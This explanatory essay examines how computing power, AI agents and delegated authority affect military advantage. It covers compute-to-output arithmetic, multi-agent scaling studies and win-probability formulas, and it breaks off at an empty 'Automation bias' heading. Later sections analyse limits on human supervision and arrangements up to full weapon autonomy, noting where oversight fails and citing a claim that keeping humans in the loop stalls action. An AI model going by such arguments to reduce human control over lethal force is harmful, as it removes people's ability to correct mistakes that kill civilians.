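# How computing power and autonomous decision-making shape military advantage

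## The claim and the terms it needs

Armies have always depended on skilled thinkers, such as analysts who read aerial photographs, planners who work out how much fuel a division burns in a week, cryptographers, and weapons designers. These people take years to train, so a government can't quickly add thousands more. AI systems now do parts of their work. A number of strategists have concluded that if machines can supply thinking that once came only from trained people, a military's output can grow with the number of machines it runs.

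In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, suggest that strategic advantage may soon depend less on scarce, highly trained labour and more on plentiful computing. Rohit Krishnan goes further in Freethink's *Cheap AI is causing a power shift in the world's militaries*, saying that the number of AI analysts a military can have will be directly proportional to the computing it can get.

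The Los Alamos paper supports the claim by comparing the cost of human and AI research. In its example, six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, look for a faster way to factor large numbers, the problem on which much encryption rests. A very efficient team might produce one promising idea a year, at a cost of $1.44 million. By the paper's estimate, AI agents can generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $300 a thousand, each attempt costs 30 cents, so the agents are better value even if each attempt has only a millionth of the team's chance of success. The comparison works because testing an algorithm costs little, since it either factors the number or it doesn't. A great deal of military thinking, such as a plan to cross a defended river, can't be tested so cheaply.

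### Compute, tokens and agents

*Compute* is the amount of calculation available to train and run AI systems, together with the chips, power and buildings that supply it. A developer uses *training compute* once, to create a model, and whoever runs the finished model uses *inference compute* each time. Grossman and Goldman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, give the example of software that looks for disloyal insiders on a computer network. Training builds the model from records of how users behave, and inference scores each user in real time.

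A country has to divide its computing capacity between training and inference. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) expresses this as a share *a* of total capacity *C* for training, which leaves (1 − *a*)*C* for inference. It puts the recent training share at nearly 70 per cent of AI data-centre capacity and forecasts a shift towards inference over the next five to ten years. The paper describes its findings as notional, but the split can matter a great deal. Reducing the training share from 70 to 40 per cent would double the capacity left for inference without adding any chips.

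The computing available for inference also affects the quality of the work. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes how developers found in autumn 2024 that models gave better answers if they spent more computation reasoning first. Many tasks that a model fails at low effort become possible with enough computation. Two armies with the same model may therefore have quite different abilities if one can use more computation on each task.

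Language models read and write *tokens*, units of text or data that are each about three quarters of an English word, so a 3,000-word intelligence summary is roughly 4,000 tokens. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million AI chips, which could produce in a day several times as much text as all the books ever written. They propose tracking this capacity as National Inference Compute, the rate at which a country can sustain useful output at a given quality. They concede that, as of February 2026, output on that scale could not yet change the foundations of national power, either because the models were not capable enough or because nobody had found the right methods. The concession deserves some weight because it comes from a company that sells tokens.

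An *AI agent* is a model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, without a person directing each step. A chatbot asked about a port describes it, while an agent assigned to keep a brigade supplied with fuel might check stocks, look up shipping schedules, run a simulation, draft an order, and start again when a ship is late.

### Delegation and the decision cycle

Whether that agent may also send the order depends on *delegation*, which means giving a machine authority to make a class of decisions that a person made before. A machine doesn't automatically get this authority because it is able to make the decisions. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the American company Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final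 call on each target. The Israeli Harpy is far older and has much less computing power, but it has had more freedom. Since the early 1990s, it has been able to find and attack enemy radars on its own.

Military writers describe the extent of delegation by the human's position relative to "the loop". A person *in the loop* approves each action. A person *on the loop* watches and can stop actions under way. When the human is *out of the loop*, nobody approves or supervises the actions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these positions to categories in the US directive on autonomous weapons, and notes that the directive requires none of them. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a looser standard than approval of every shot.

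The loop is the *decision cycle*, the time a force needs to sense, interpret, decide and act once. American officers know it as the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that a human in the loop suits decisions that commit a force or risk escalation, while a human on the loop lets the machine act at its own speed.

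*Military advantage* here means strength relative to a particular opponent, so it cannot be determined from the amount of computing power a force has. A force that completes its decision cycle in 24 hours makes three decisions for every one made by an opponent that needs 72 hours. It has no such advantage over an opponent that also needs 24 hours, even though its computers are just as fast.

### From chips to a political result

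The claim that compute wins wars depends on a chain of causes. Chips and power produce machine work, which is used to make decisions delegated to machines. Those decisions cause physical or digital effects, such as a sunk ship or a disabled network, and the effects bring about the political result the war is fought for, such as a government giving up its demands.

A military system that relies on computing power can fail at several steps, and a failure at any of them wastes the resources spent on the earlier ones. One example is a kind of small attack drone that Ukraine has used, which Grossman and Goldman describe in detail. A pilot flies it towards a tank and, while still outside the range of Russian jamming, hands control to an onboard vision model. The model compares each new video frame with the patch of pixels that showed the tank and scores the likely new positions, and the drone steers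 for the one with the best score. If the battery cannot power the chip, the model produces nothing. If the chip runs but the pilot has no permission to hand over control, the jamming cuts the radio link and the drone crashes. If the pilot has permission, the drone may still hit a plywood decoy. Even if it destroys a real tank, the enemy may still hold the village and refuse to negotiate.

People in a data centre can easily overlook a break early in the chain. Kyle Dotterrer, an Army captain, wrote in 2026 for West Point's Modern War Institute that a model which performs brilliantly in Virginia is irrelevant to operations if it cannot run on the hardware in the field. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that a feast is no use to a man whose jaw "is wired shut".

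Compute and delegation are adjacent links in the chain, and each limits the value of the other. If a system proposes forty targets a minute to an officer who needs five minutes to judge each one, the officer can clear only twelve an hour, and doubling the compute won't change that. A system without authority to act can only give advice, which is useful only if someone has time to use it. Giving authority to a system without compute is worse. A land mine, for example, has complete authority to kill but responds only to pressure. In 2003 US Patriot air-defence batteries, whose software had mistaken friendly aircraft for missiles, shot down two allied jets and killed three airmen. *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* (Hughes, 2020) cites the Patriot cases as a warning about shorter decision cycles.

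### Computing in war before 2020

Armies used calculation well before they had computers. Grossman and Goldman point to the artillery tables of the American Civil War, which statisticians' methods and test firings made more accurate. In the Second World War, Britain's codebreakers at Bletchley Park used electromechanical machines called bombes to search for the settings of the German Enigma cipher, and from 1944 used the electronic Colossus against a harder teleprinter cipher. The Germans changed the Enigma settings daily, so a slow answer was often useless. All this work produced only advice, which was sometimes extremely valuable but could still fail to change the outcome. In May 1941 the Allied commander on Crete had the outline of the German invasion plan from decrypts, but Germany still took the island.

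British air defence in 1940 depended more on organisation than on machinery. Radar operators reported to an underground filter room, where staff reconciled the reports and passed a single picture to the fighter controllers. The controllers used the "Tizzy angle", a rule of thumb for setting a fighter's course towards a bomber. It took very little calculation but helped make radar effective. According to Grossman and Goldman, it raised the interception rate to about 90 per cent when the bomber's altitude was known, and saved several minutes each time.

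The United States automated much the same job during the Cold War. Its SAGE system, which began operating in 1958, linked radars to vacuum-tube computers that tracked aircraft and could send steering commands directly to interceptors. SAGE was built to defend against bombers and could not stop intercontinental ballistic missiles, which the Soviet Union had first tested in 1957.

In the 1990s American planners hoped that "network-centric warfare" would join sensors, commanders and weapons into a "system of systems" and give US forces an unprecedented shared view of the battlefield. Hughes, an Air Force pilot, judges that it failed to live up to the promise, and quotes a commentator's quip that a "fog of systems" had replaced the fog of war. This is more a judgment than a proven finding, and some of the networking plainly worked. In Iraq in 2007 the National Security Agency deployed a system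 against roadside bombs that combined intercepted signals with satellite images and reports from raids. Processing the data in Iraq cut the time information took to reach troops from days or weeks to hours or even minutes, according to Grossman and Goldman. But networking did not fulfill the more ambitious promise that enough connected information would make war transparent.

### The theory of agentic warfare

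*Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* (Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer, April 2025) sets out a new version of that ambition, in which AI agents take over much of the work of a military staff. Jensen teaches at Marine Corps University. Tadross and Strohmeyer are executives at Scale AI, which does substantial business with the US Defense Department, and the article declares their commercial interest.

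Jensen and colleagues describe separate agents for intelligence, logistics, planning and operations that draw on similar knowledge but weigh it from different perspectives and with different incentives. The agents would debate options, discard some and forward the rest to human officers. They would also revise war plans overnight using live data, so that officers see proposed changes each morning instead of relying on a staff's occasional revisions. In a crisis, the agents would propose responses within seconds, whereas Western militaries traditionally work in cycles of 24 to 72 hours. The force could then detect an enemy's intentions and move first, with a smaller staff and with humans on the loop. Jensen and colleagues expect the first country to do this to gain an advantage "overwhelmingly decisive at every level of warfare", and they warn that a country that falls behind may never catch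 up.

The article supports this with an invented scenario and no measurements. In the scenario, a logistics agent detects that iron, copper and coal prices resemble those before Japan's attack on Port Arthur in 1904, and about three minutes later a warning reaches human planners. The intelligence agent finds the evidence inconclusive, which points to a weakness in the argument. Faster processing helps only if the data contain the enemy's intention, and an agent that issues warnings based on copper prices will often raise false alarms. It is also doubtful that the first mover's lead would be permanent. Dotterrer reports that models with openly published weights trail the best by only three months, which leaves little time to lock in an advantage that depends on the model itself.

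Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) goes further, saying that keeping humans in the loop stalls action and that some systems may need full autonomy for extended periods where an enemy blocks communications. Military practice has moved in the same direction, but unevenly. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) recounts that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System in the war with Iran. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool very close to what the theory called for. But by November, Mitchell (2026) was reporting in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* that some early results in the US services had not lived up to the hype.

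### Where strategists disagree

Most of the disagreement is about which link in the chain is scarce. One camp sees compute as the deciding resource. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* compares it to oil and steel because it is scarce, concentrated in few hands and open to control, and adds that it may eventually convert directly into mental labour. A second camp emphasises industry and large numbers of cheap weapons. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that a rival need not match American data centres if its weapons cost thousands of dollars and reliably destroy ones that cost millions. A third camp, which includes Dotterrer, puts organisation first, a view supported by the US military's January 2026 AI strategy, which calls adoption rates "decisive variables".

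The last group doubts that any of this removes uncertainty from war. Hughes expects AI to make war more uncertain, because it gives both sides new ways to deceive each other and less time to notice. Burdette and colleagues' 2026 report for the research organisation RAND, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, advises the US military to use AI for deception as well as for mass. According to ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots*, the reasoning is that even a superintelligent machine cannot analyse information it does not have, and an opponent with enough cheap decoys can keep that information hidden.

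## How computation turns into military output

A production function is a formula that calculates the output of a process from the quantities of its inputs. Economists use production functions for factories, with labour and machines as the inputs, and some have tried applying them to battles. *On the Production of Victory* (2002) uses a "military production function" to analyse success in battles from 1600 to 1973. For computing power, the easiest output to count is finished staff work, such as a translated intercept, a checked supply plan or a list of the ships in a port.

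Suppose a force can process *K* tokens a day and spends *t* tokens on each task. It finishes *K*/*t* tasks. If a share *q* of the results is good enough to use, its useful output is

*Y* = (*K* / *t*) × *q*

Buying chips raises a force's computing power, *K*. But the quality of its work on each task, *q*, depends on reasoning time, *t*, because a model usually does better when it reasons for longer. A force with extra computing power therefore has to choose between doing more tasks and doing each one better.

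### More copies or longer thinking

Running more copies of a model raises output roughly in proportion, as long as the tasks are independent. A force that translates 10,000 intercepted messages a day can translate 20,000 with twice the chips, since no translation has to wait for another. Krishnan's claim in Freethink that the number of AI analysts will be proportional to computing power fits this kind of work well, as long as the force has more messages to translate.

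Giving a model more computation to work on a single problem usually brings diminishing returns. Some unusually clean evidence comes from Hex, a board game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained programs to play Hex and varied how much they searched before each move. Playing strength followed an S-shaped curve, rising with more search and then levelling off. A program given ten times the training compute needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. Training is done once, while search is repeated for every problem, so extra training makes more sense for a model that will handle millions of routine tasks, and extra search for a question that will come up only once.

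Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets 20 per cent of tasks right with 100,000 tokens each, 40 per cent with a million and 60 per cent with ten million. With a trillion tokens a day, it would produce 2 million correct answers at the lowest effort, 400,000 at the middle one and 60,000 at the highest. For sorting photographs, the lowest effort is clearly best. But if a commander needs to know whether one particular missile brigade has left its barracks, correct answers to other questions are no substitute. The lowest effort also produces 8 million wrong answers, which somebody has to separate from the correct ones.

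A force can also set many copies to work on the same problem. Ten independent attempts, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, have an 89 per cent chance of producing at least one right answer. They use the same million tokens as a single attempt with a 40 per cent chance. The Los Alamos factoring example looked so favourable because a test that takes little computation picks out the attempt that worked. Without a test, the force must choose among the ten answers by voting or guessing.

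Voting among copies of one model helps only if they make different mistakes, and they often make the same ones. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), named after the finding that each person contributes less as their group grows, uses a small trial to estimate how many of *N* agents contribute independent evidence. Adding agents continues to help if a parameter in its formula, β, is above zero, but when β is near zero the benefit has a hard ceiling and further agents add almost nothing.

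### From chips to staff tasks

Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, for example, has the computing power of 109,880 Nvidia H100 chips, according to estimates from the research group Epoch AI used in *AI Sovereignty*, by Timothy Clancy and Asmeret Naugle. At 4 petaFLOPS (4 million billion calculations a second) per chip, the total is about 440,000 petaFLOPS, or 0.44 zettaFLOPS.

Most of that capacity goes unused. The paper assumes that chips doing inference run 40 per cent of the time, and that they deliver only a tenth of their theoretical speed because memory can't supply data fast enough. That leaves 4 per cent, or about 17,600 petaFLOPS. (The paper's illustration stops at 40 per cent, apparently because it omits the last multiplication.) Clancy and Naugle checked their method against reported training runs, and its estimates of duration were between 0.69 and 1.76 times the real ones.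 This supports the training figures reasonably well, but the check did not cover inference, where loads vary more.

Converting calculations into tasks requires two more assumptions, the size of the model and the number of tokens per task, and both are guesses. A language model performs roughly two calculations per token for every parameter it uses (parameters are the numbers set during training). If the model uses 100 billion parameters, each chip processes 800 tokens a second and the whole site processes 88 million, or 7.6 trillion a day. If a staff task takes a million tokens of reading and writing, the site completes 7.6 million tasks a day, as many as about 1.5 million officers would complete at five tasks each.

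The figure of one million tokens is the least certain assumption here. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents an average of only 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, while an agent that reads a whole division's logistics records could easily use ten million. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Staff tasks a day |
|---|---|
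| Starting case | 7.6 million |
| The model uses 1 trillion parameters per token | 760,000 |
| Chips deliver 1 per cent of theoretical speed while running | 760,000 |
| Chips deliver 30 per cent | 23 million |
| Training takes 70 per cent of the site | 2.3 million |
| A task takes 10 million tokens | 760,000 |
| A task takes 4,800 tokens | 1.6 billion |
| Half the results are unusable | 3.8 million |

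The bigger model, the 1 per cent delivery rate and the ten-million-token task together reduce the output to 7,600 tasks a day, a thousandth of the starting case. An estimate that varies this much can't support a precise comparison between two armies, but it does show that an army should first measure its tokens per task and share of usable results. Both depend on the army's own work, and it could find them by running a few hundred real tasks.

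Even the low figure might exceed demand. No headquarters has 7.6 million separate questions a day worth answering, and officers must review the answers and can only handle so many.

### When the work has to be shared

The calculation assumes that one agent can finish a task alone. A campaign plan is too large for one agent, and when several agents share the work, output depends on how well the work can be divided.

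Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, tested this in a study first released in December 2025 and later extended to 260 combinations of model, task and team. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each worked either as a single agent or in one of four kinds of team. In the simplest, the agents worked separately and a final step combined their answers. The other three had an orchestrator that assigned and checked the work, agents that debated as equals, or both. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total token budget.

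| Type of task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Sequential planning | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Overall, teams did 0.3 per cent worse on average than single agents. The logs show why teams did best in financial analysis and worst in planning. In financial analysis, one agent could read regulatory news while others went through company filings and operations, and an orchestrator combined the findings. The planning task came from the video game Minecraft, where an agent makes a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. Teams invented extra jobs to divide up, such as checking an inventory that every agent could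 already see, and used their tokens on messages. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time, which is the best-supported pattern in the study.

By analogy, watching 300 ports should suit a team of agents, since each port is a separate job. A river crossing is more like the Minecraft wall, because the engineers can't build the bridge until the infantry has cleared the far bank, and the tanks can't cross until the engineers have finished.

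In the study, agents working separately failed 63 per cent of tasks, about 1.2 times the single agent's rate of 53 per cent. They also had an "error amplification" of 17.2, against 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator. This figure comes from the agents' logs and reflects extra work caused by failures of coordination, so it doesn't mean that the separate agents failed 17 times as often. Once Kim and colleagues allowed for other features of the teams, error amplification no longer predicted performance by itself.

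Unchecked errors can still accumulate. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that if any one agent's mistake spoils the result and nobody checks, *n* agents fail at most *n* times as often as one. With ten agents that each err 5 per cent of the time, the result is wrong 40 per cent of the time. A checker that catches four errors in five reduces this to just under 10 per cent.

The equal token budget limits how far the study's results apply to an army. Larger teams had to split the same number of tokens, so each agent had fewer to reason with. That is a fair test for a force with a fixed supply of computing power. A force with spare chips could give every new agent a full budget, but Kim and colleagues did not test that.

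Amdahl's law, an old rule from computing, limits how much time extra workers can save. If a share *p* of a job can run in parallel, *s* workers can speed it up by at most 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If a staff spends 72 hours producing a plan, 12 of them on steps that must be done in sequence, no number of agents can bring the total below 12 hours. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave teams of one to five agents sets of twenty coding jobs. When eighteen of the jobs were independent, teams typically finished about 2.2 times as fast as one agent, which was below the law's limit. When sixteen depended on one another, extra agents gave almost no speedup.

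Newer studies mostly find that the benefit of adding agents depends on the task. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rose and then fell as the number of agents increased, while token use grew with the square of that number. On logic problems, one model's accuracy was about 27 per cent lower with eight agents than with one. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) found that larger teams usually did better, though in one case three agents beat five, and that a small team with a good memory of earlier tasks could outperform a larger one.

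*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) tests teams of up to thirty agents and uses a distinction from psychology between tasks where one correct member is enough and tasks that average everyone's judgment. Codebreaking is a task of the first kind, and estimating enemy strength is one of the second. Thirty agents is still a small staff, so these results don't establish a limit on what much larger teams could do, particularly on problems whose answers a computer can check.

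### Measuring a whole country

Pruet and colleagues propose a measure called National Inference Compute, which extends the Omaha calculation to the output a country can sustain at a given quality. They estimate that the United States has five million AI chips, which would produce 4 billion tokens a second if all of them did inference at 800 tokens per second each.

Without the words "at a given quality", a country could multiply its score by ten by switching to a model a tenth of the size. But someone has to choose the test of quality, and a model that passes a mathematics test may still be poor at finding missile launchers. The measure also does not account for efficiency, so a country whose models need half as many tokens per task gets twice the work from the same score. And it counts a chip in Nebraska in full even if no ship at sea can connect to it. Pruet and colleagues suggest a companion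 measure, Compute Mobilization Latency, for the delay before a government can put its chips to national use.

*AI Sovereignty* proposes four numbers instead of one. The first is the zettaFLOPS a country has available for running agentic AI. The other three count its frontier models in the newest generation, in the last three generations, and in total. Counting by generation follows an analogy with air power, where a few fifth-generation fighters can beat a larger fleet of second-generation ones. The counts include foreign models that a country has acquired, so the paper adds two percentages, the share of the computing power and the share of the models that are the country's own.

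Counting models makes sense as a sign that a country can keep producing them, but it is an odd measure of strength. Unlike a single fighter aircraft, a single excellent model can run on every chip a country owns, so a second model of the same quality may add very little. Clancy and Naugle acknowledge that the boundaries between generations are also arbitrary at this stage. They leave out better chip manufacturing, more efficient training, poisoned training data and sabotaged chips. Two countries with equal zettaFLOPS could therefore get very different amounts of work done, and neither proposal counts completed military tasks.

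### From a compute lead to a chance of winning

Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times its adversary's computing could make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace. For a fight, the same question needs a formula that turns a lead in resources into a chance of victory. Economists call this a contest success function. If the two sides commit resources *A* and *B*, the commonest version gives the first side a chance of

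*p* = *A*^*m* / (*A*^*m* + *B*^*m*)

The exponent *m* sets how much a lead matters, and *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (Hirshleifer, 2000) calls it the decisiveness parameter. With a tenfold lead, the stronger side's probability of winning, *p*, is 0.76 if *m* is 0.5, 0.91 if *m* is 1, and 0.99 if *m* is 2. Anyone who says that a tenfold lead in compute would be decisive is making a claim about *m*, usually without giving a value. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, an earlier paper by Hirshleifer, notes that *p* can also stand for a side's share of the prize.

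That paper compares the ratio formula with one based on the difference between the sides, *p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*k*(*A* − *B*))), where *k* plays a role similar to *m*. Suppose one country has 2 zettaFLOPS and its rival has 1, and both then grow tenfold. The ratio formula with *m* = 1 gives the leader a 0.67 chance of winning both before and after the growth. The difference formula with *k* = 0.5 gives 0.62 before and 0.99 after. The choice of formula therefore determines whether equal proportional growth leaves the balance unchanged or turns a modest lead into near-certain victory.

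Experiments can determine *m* for games. Jones trained about 200 Hex programs on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 versions and ran some 700 million matches. In the range where more compute still helped, a program with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the time. A tenfold lead added 500 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 95 per cent of games and to an *m* of about 1.25. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports an *m* of roughly 1.3 from the same data and similarly steady gains in Connect Four and Pentago until the programs reached perfect play.

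Jones also describes a toy model that behaves in nearly the same way. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. Every number drawn is equally likely to be the highest, so a player with twice its opponent's compute wins two-thirds of the time. The model is equivalent to the ratio formula with *m* = 1. Jones suggests that compute in Hex may give a player a larger pool of strategies, and that whoever picks the better strategy wins. Jones treats the similarity between Hex and the model as a coincidence until it appears in other games too.

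These values are hard to apply to war because war differs from Hex in several ways. Both Hex players see the whole board, so calculation can reduce any uncertainty that remains, whereas a general may not know where half the enemy's launchers are. Hex programs also learned from vast numbers of practice games played under the real rules, while nobody can rehearse a war over Taiwan a million times and check the results. Jones cancelled out the advantage of moving first by having each pair of programs swap sides, which countries at war can't do. Elo ratings also assume that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. This often fails in war, since a submarine may sink a carrier whose aircraft would destroy the submarine's home port.

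Data from real battles do not settle which form of contest success function is more plausible. The economist Sung-Ha Hwang fitted several to battles in seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War, and notes that there is no consensus. Those battles also can't give a value of *m* for AI.

Putting compute straight into the formula has a more basic problem. A side with no data centres would lose every time, which is unrealistic because armies also have soldiers, shells and terrain. Suppose instead that strength is compute to the power 0.2 multiplied by everything else to the power 0.8, and that *m* for overall strength is 2. A tenfold lead in compute between otherwise equal sides then gives a 0.72 chance of winning, rather than 0.99. If the side with ten times the compute has half as much of everything else, its chance falls to 0.45. The 0.2 is invented, and its size is roughly what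 strategists who put compute first and those who put industry first disagree about.

### Planning depth and traps

In all these formulas, the chance of winning rises smoothly with compute. Pruet and colleagues describe how it could jump instead, which would also affect a rival's incentive to attack early. A planner's horizon is the number of successive decisions over which it can reliably judge consequences, given its time, computing power and the noise in its information. Some operations contain traps, which are moves that look attractive but turn out badly several steps later. Their example is a reorganisation of supply lines. A side whose horizon is shorter than the trap sees the move's appeal but can't foresee the bad outcome.

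In a small example, Blue can leave its fuel depot where it is, which is worth 0, or move it across a river.

| Move | Running value to Blue |
|---|---|
| 1. Blue moves the depot across the river | +2 |
| 2. Red falls back | +3 |
| 3. Blue's brigade advances | +5 |
| 4. Red destroys the only bridge | +4 |
| 5. The depot runs dry and Red captures the brigade | −15 |

A planner that looks four moves ahead values the plan at +4 and carries it out, while one that looks five moves ahead stays put. If each move has ten plausible options and the planner checks every sequence, looking four moves ahead takes 10,000 checks and looking five moves ahead takes 100,000. Blue therefore makes the same mistake with capacity for 90,000 checks as with capacity for 10,000. Increasing capacity by one-ninth, from 90,000 to 100,000 checks, lets Blue look five moves ahead and saves the brigade.

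If Red loses 2 when Blue declines the bait and gains 15 when Blue takes it, the trap is worth setting whenever Blue's chance of taking the bait is above about 12 per cent. Red should set many traps against an opponent with a short horizon, and AI could make them easier to design.

The argument works for a single trap but is weaker for a whole war. A campaign contains many traps of different depths, and a side that can see one move further escapes some and still falls into others, so its overall results improve gradually rather than in jumps. Jones looked for sudden improvements in Hex as compute increased and found none. Searching deeper also takes much more compute. In the example, seeing one extra move takes ten times as much, although a good program would need less because it would ignore hopeless sequences.

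Blue could avoid this trap without foreseeing it, either by following an old rule against depending on a single bridge or by keeping a few days' reserve of fuel. Forecasting errors also limit how far ahead Blue can usefully plan. If Blue predicts each move correctly 80 per cent of the time, it gets all five right only about a third of the time. Nor can Blue find out whether Red has mined the bridge by adding more chips.

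## Human supervision as the limit on delegation

A force with plenty of computing power and a good plan may still have to wait while a person approves each step. If its machines generate *M* proposed actions an hour and *n* reviewers each spend *r* minutes per action, the force can carry out the smaller of *M* and 60*n*/*r* actions an hour. Extra chips raise only *M*, so the number of actions stops growing once the reviewers are fully occupied.

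If a review takes two minutes, one officer can review 30 proposed actions an hour. A system that proposes 3,000 an hour therefore needs 100 officers on duty at a time, or 300 to cover a full day in eight-hour shifts. A single officer reviewing every proposal would have 1.2 seconds for each.

Planned air strikes are some way from this limit. Patricia Brennan, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, writes in the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day of the 2026 war. Reviewing 1,000 targets for two minutes each would take 33 hours, which two continuously staffed posts could finish in a day. Even an hour per target would require only 42 people on duty at a time, plus more to review the proposals they rejected. The limit matters much more when decisions cannot wait, such as when a dozen missiles are approaching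 a ship.

Amdahl's law limits how much time a team of agents can save on a plan, and it also applies to human review. Suppose people account for 20 minutes of a 100-minute decision cycle.

| Machine work | Human work | Whole cycle | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 minutes | 20 minutes | 100 minutes | none |
| 8 minutes | 20 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.6 times |
| 0.8 minutes | 20 minutes | 20.8 minutes | 4.8 times |
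| No time at all | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 5 times |
| 8 minutes | 10 minutes | 18 minutes | 5.6 times |

Human work takes a fifth of this cycle, so even infinitely fast machines would make the cycle only five times as fast. A force that made its machines ten times faster and also halved the human work would speed up the cycle more.

Brennan reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, making that step about 600 times faster. If the crew then needs five minutes to choose a new route, the whole process is only about six times faster, though that may still save the aircraft.

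### How many machines one person can supervise

An operator supervising several drones has to keep returning to each of them. In 2003 the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a measure called *fan-out*, the number of machines one person can manage. It depends on *neglect time*, which is how long a machine performs acceptably without attention, and *interaction time*, which is how long the operator then needs to restore acceptable performance.

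Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If a drone can fly alone for four and a half minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 300/30, or 10. Doubling the neglect time through better autonomy would raise this to 19, as would halving the interaction time through better controls.

The formula assumes that the drones take turns, but two may need help at once, and one then has to wait. Mary Cummings, who studies how people work with automation, and her colleagues later added waiting time to interaction time. If each drone waits 30 seconds on average, the fan-out falls from 10 to 5.5. In an ambush, all the drones might need help in the same minute.

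In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight to urgent new targets. With 16 missiles, the operators performed significantly worse and understood less of what was happening. The study suggests that performance drops once an operator is busy more than 70 per cent of the time. By that rule, the drone operator should have seven drones rather than ten.

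*Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a US military research exercise in which one commander supervised a much larger number of machines, more than 100 drones and ground vehicles in a mock city. The commander chose tactics for groups, and software assigned the vehicles. Estimates of the commander's workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the missions succeeded. This is consistent with the Navy result, because the commander directed groups, while the Navy operators had to decide about each missile. But the exercise used no live weapons, so it is much better evidence about steering a swarm than about judging whom it may kill.

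### Ways to relax the limit

A force can reduce review work by having people approve several actions at once or review fewer actions. The table uses invented figures to show how many reviewers a force would need for 3,000 actions an hour.

| Arrangement | Assumption | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | Two minutes each | 100 |
| A person approves classes of action | 50 actions in a class, ten minutes per class | 10 |
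| A second machine checks every action | It refers 5 per cent to a person, for two minutes each | 5 |
| A person intervenes by exception | The system flags 1 per cent, for two minutes each | 1 |
| The machine has full autonomy within set bounds | People set the bounds beforehand | 0 |

An officer who approves a class of action might allow attacks on any rocket launcher in one valley for the next two hours. The officer then has ten minutes for one decision, which may be a better use of time than fifty hurried reviews. US policy still treats this as having a human in the loop. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US directive on autonomous weapons lets a semi-autonomous weapon engage "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. However, one bad approval can lead to fifty bad attacks. An approval can also become wrong later, for instance if lorries full of refugees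 enter the valley.

With a human "on the loop", the machine acts on its own and a supervisor steps in only to stop a mistake. This saves a great deal of time if most actions are sound. But if the machine fires ten seconds after showing its choice, and judging that choice takes two minutes, the power to stop it is of little use. The system can help by flagging low-confidence cases for review, but this misses the mistakes it makes with high confidence. If 3,000 actions include 60 mistakes, and the system flags 30 actions of which 20 are mistakes, the other 40 mistakes go ahead without review.

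A second machine can check every action without fatigue. If it catches 80 per cent of the 60 mistakes, 12 remain, but if it was trained on the same images as the first machine and catches only 20 per cent, 48 remain. A check is therefore more useful when it relies on different evidence, such as a radar return to test a camera's identification or a fixed list of hospitals.

With full autonomy, people set the area, the period, the types of target and the number of shots, and the machine chooses and attacks targets within those limits. It can act at its own speed and keep working when jamming cuts its link, but nobody can correct it. The limits reduce the possible damage without making mistakes less likely. Forty munitions released for an hour over an empty stretch of sea can hit at most forty wrong targets, and few of those strikes would harm civilians, but the same forty could do far more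 damage over a town.

### Automation bias

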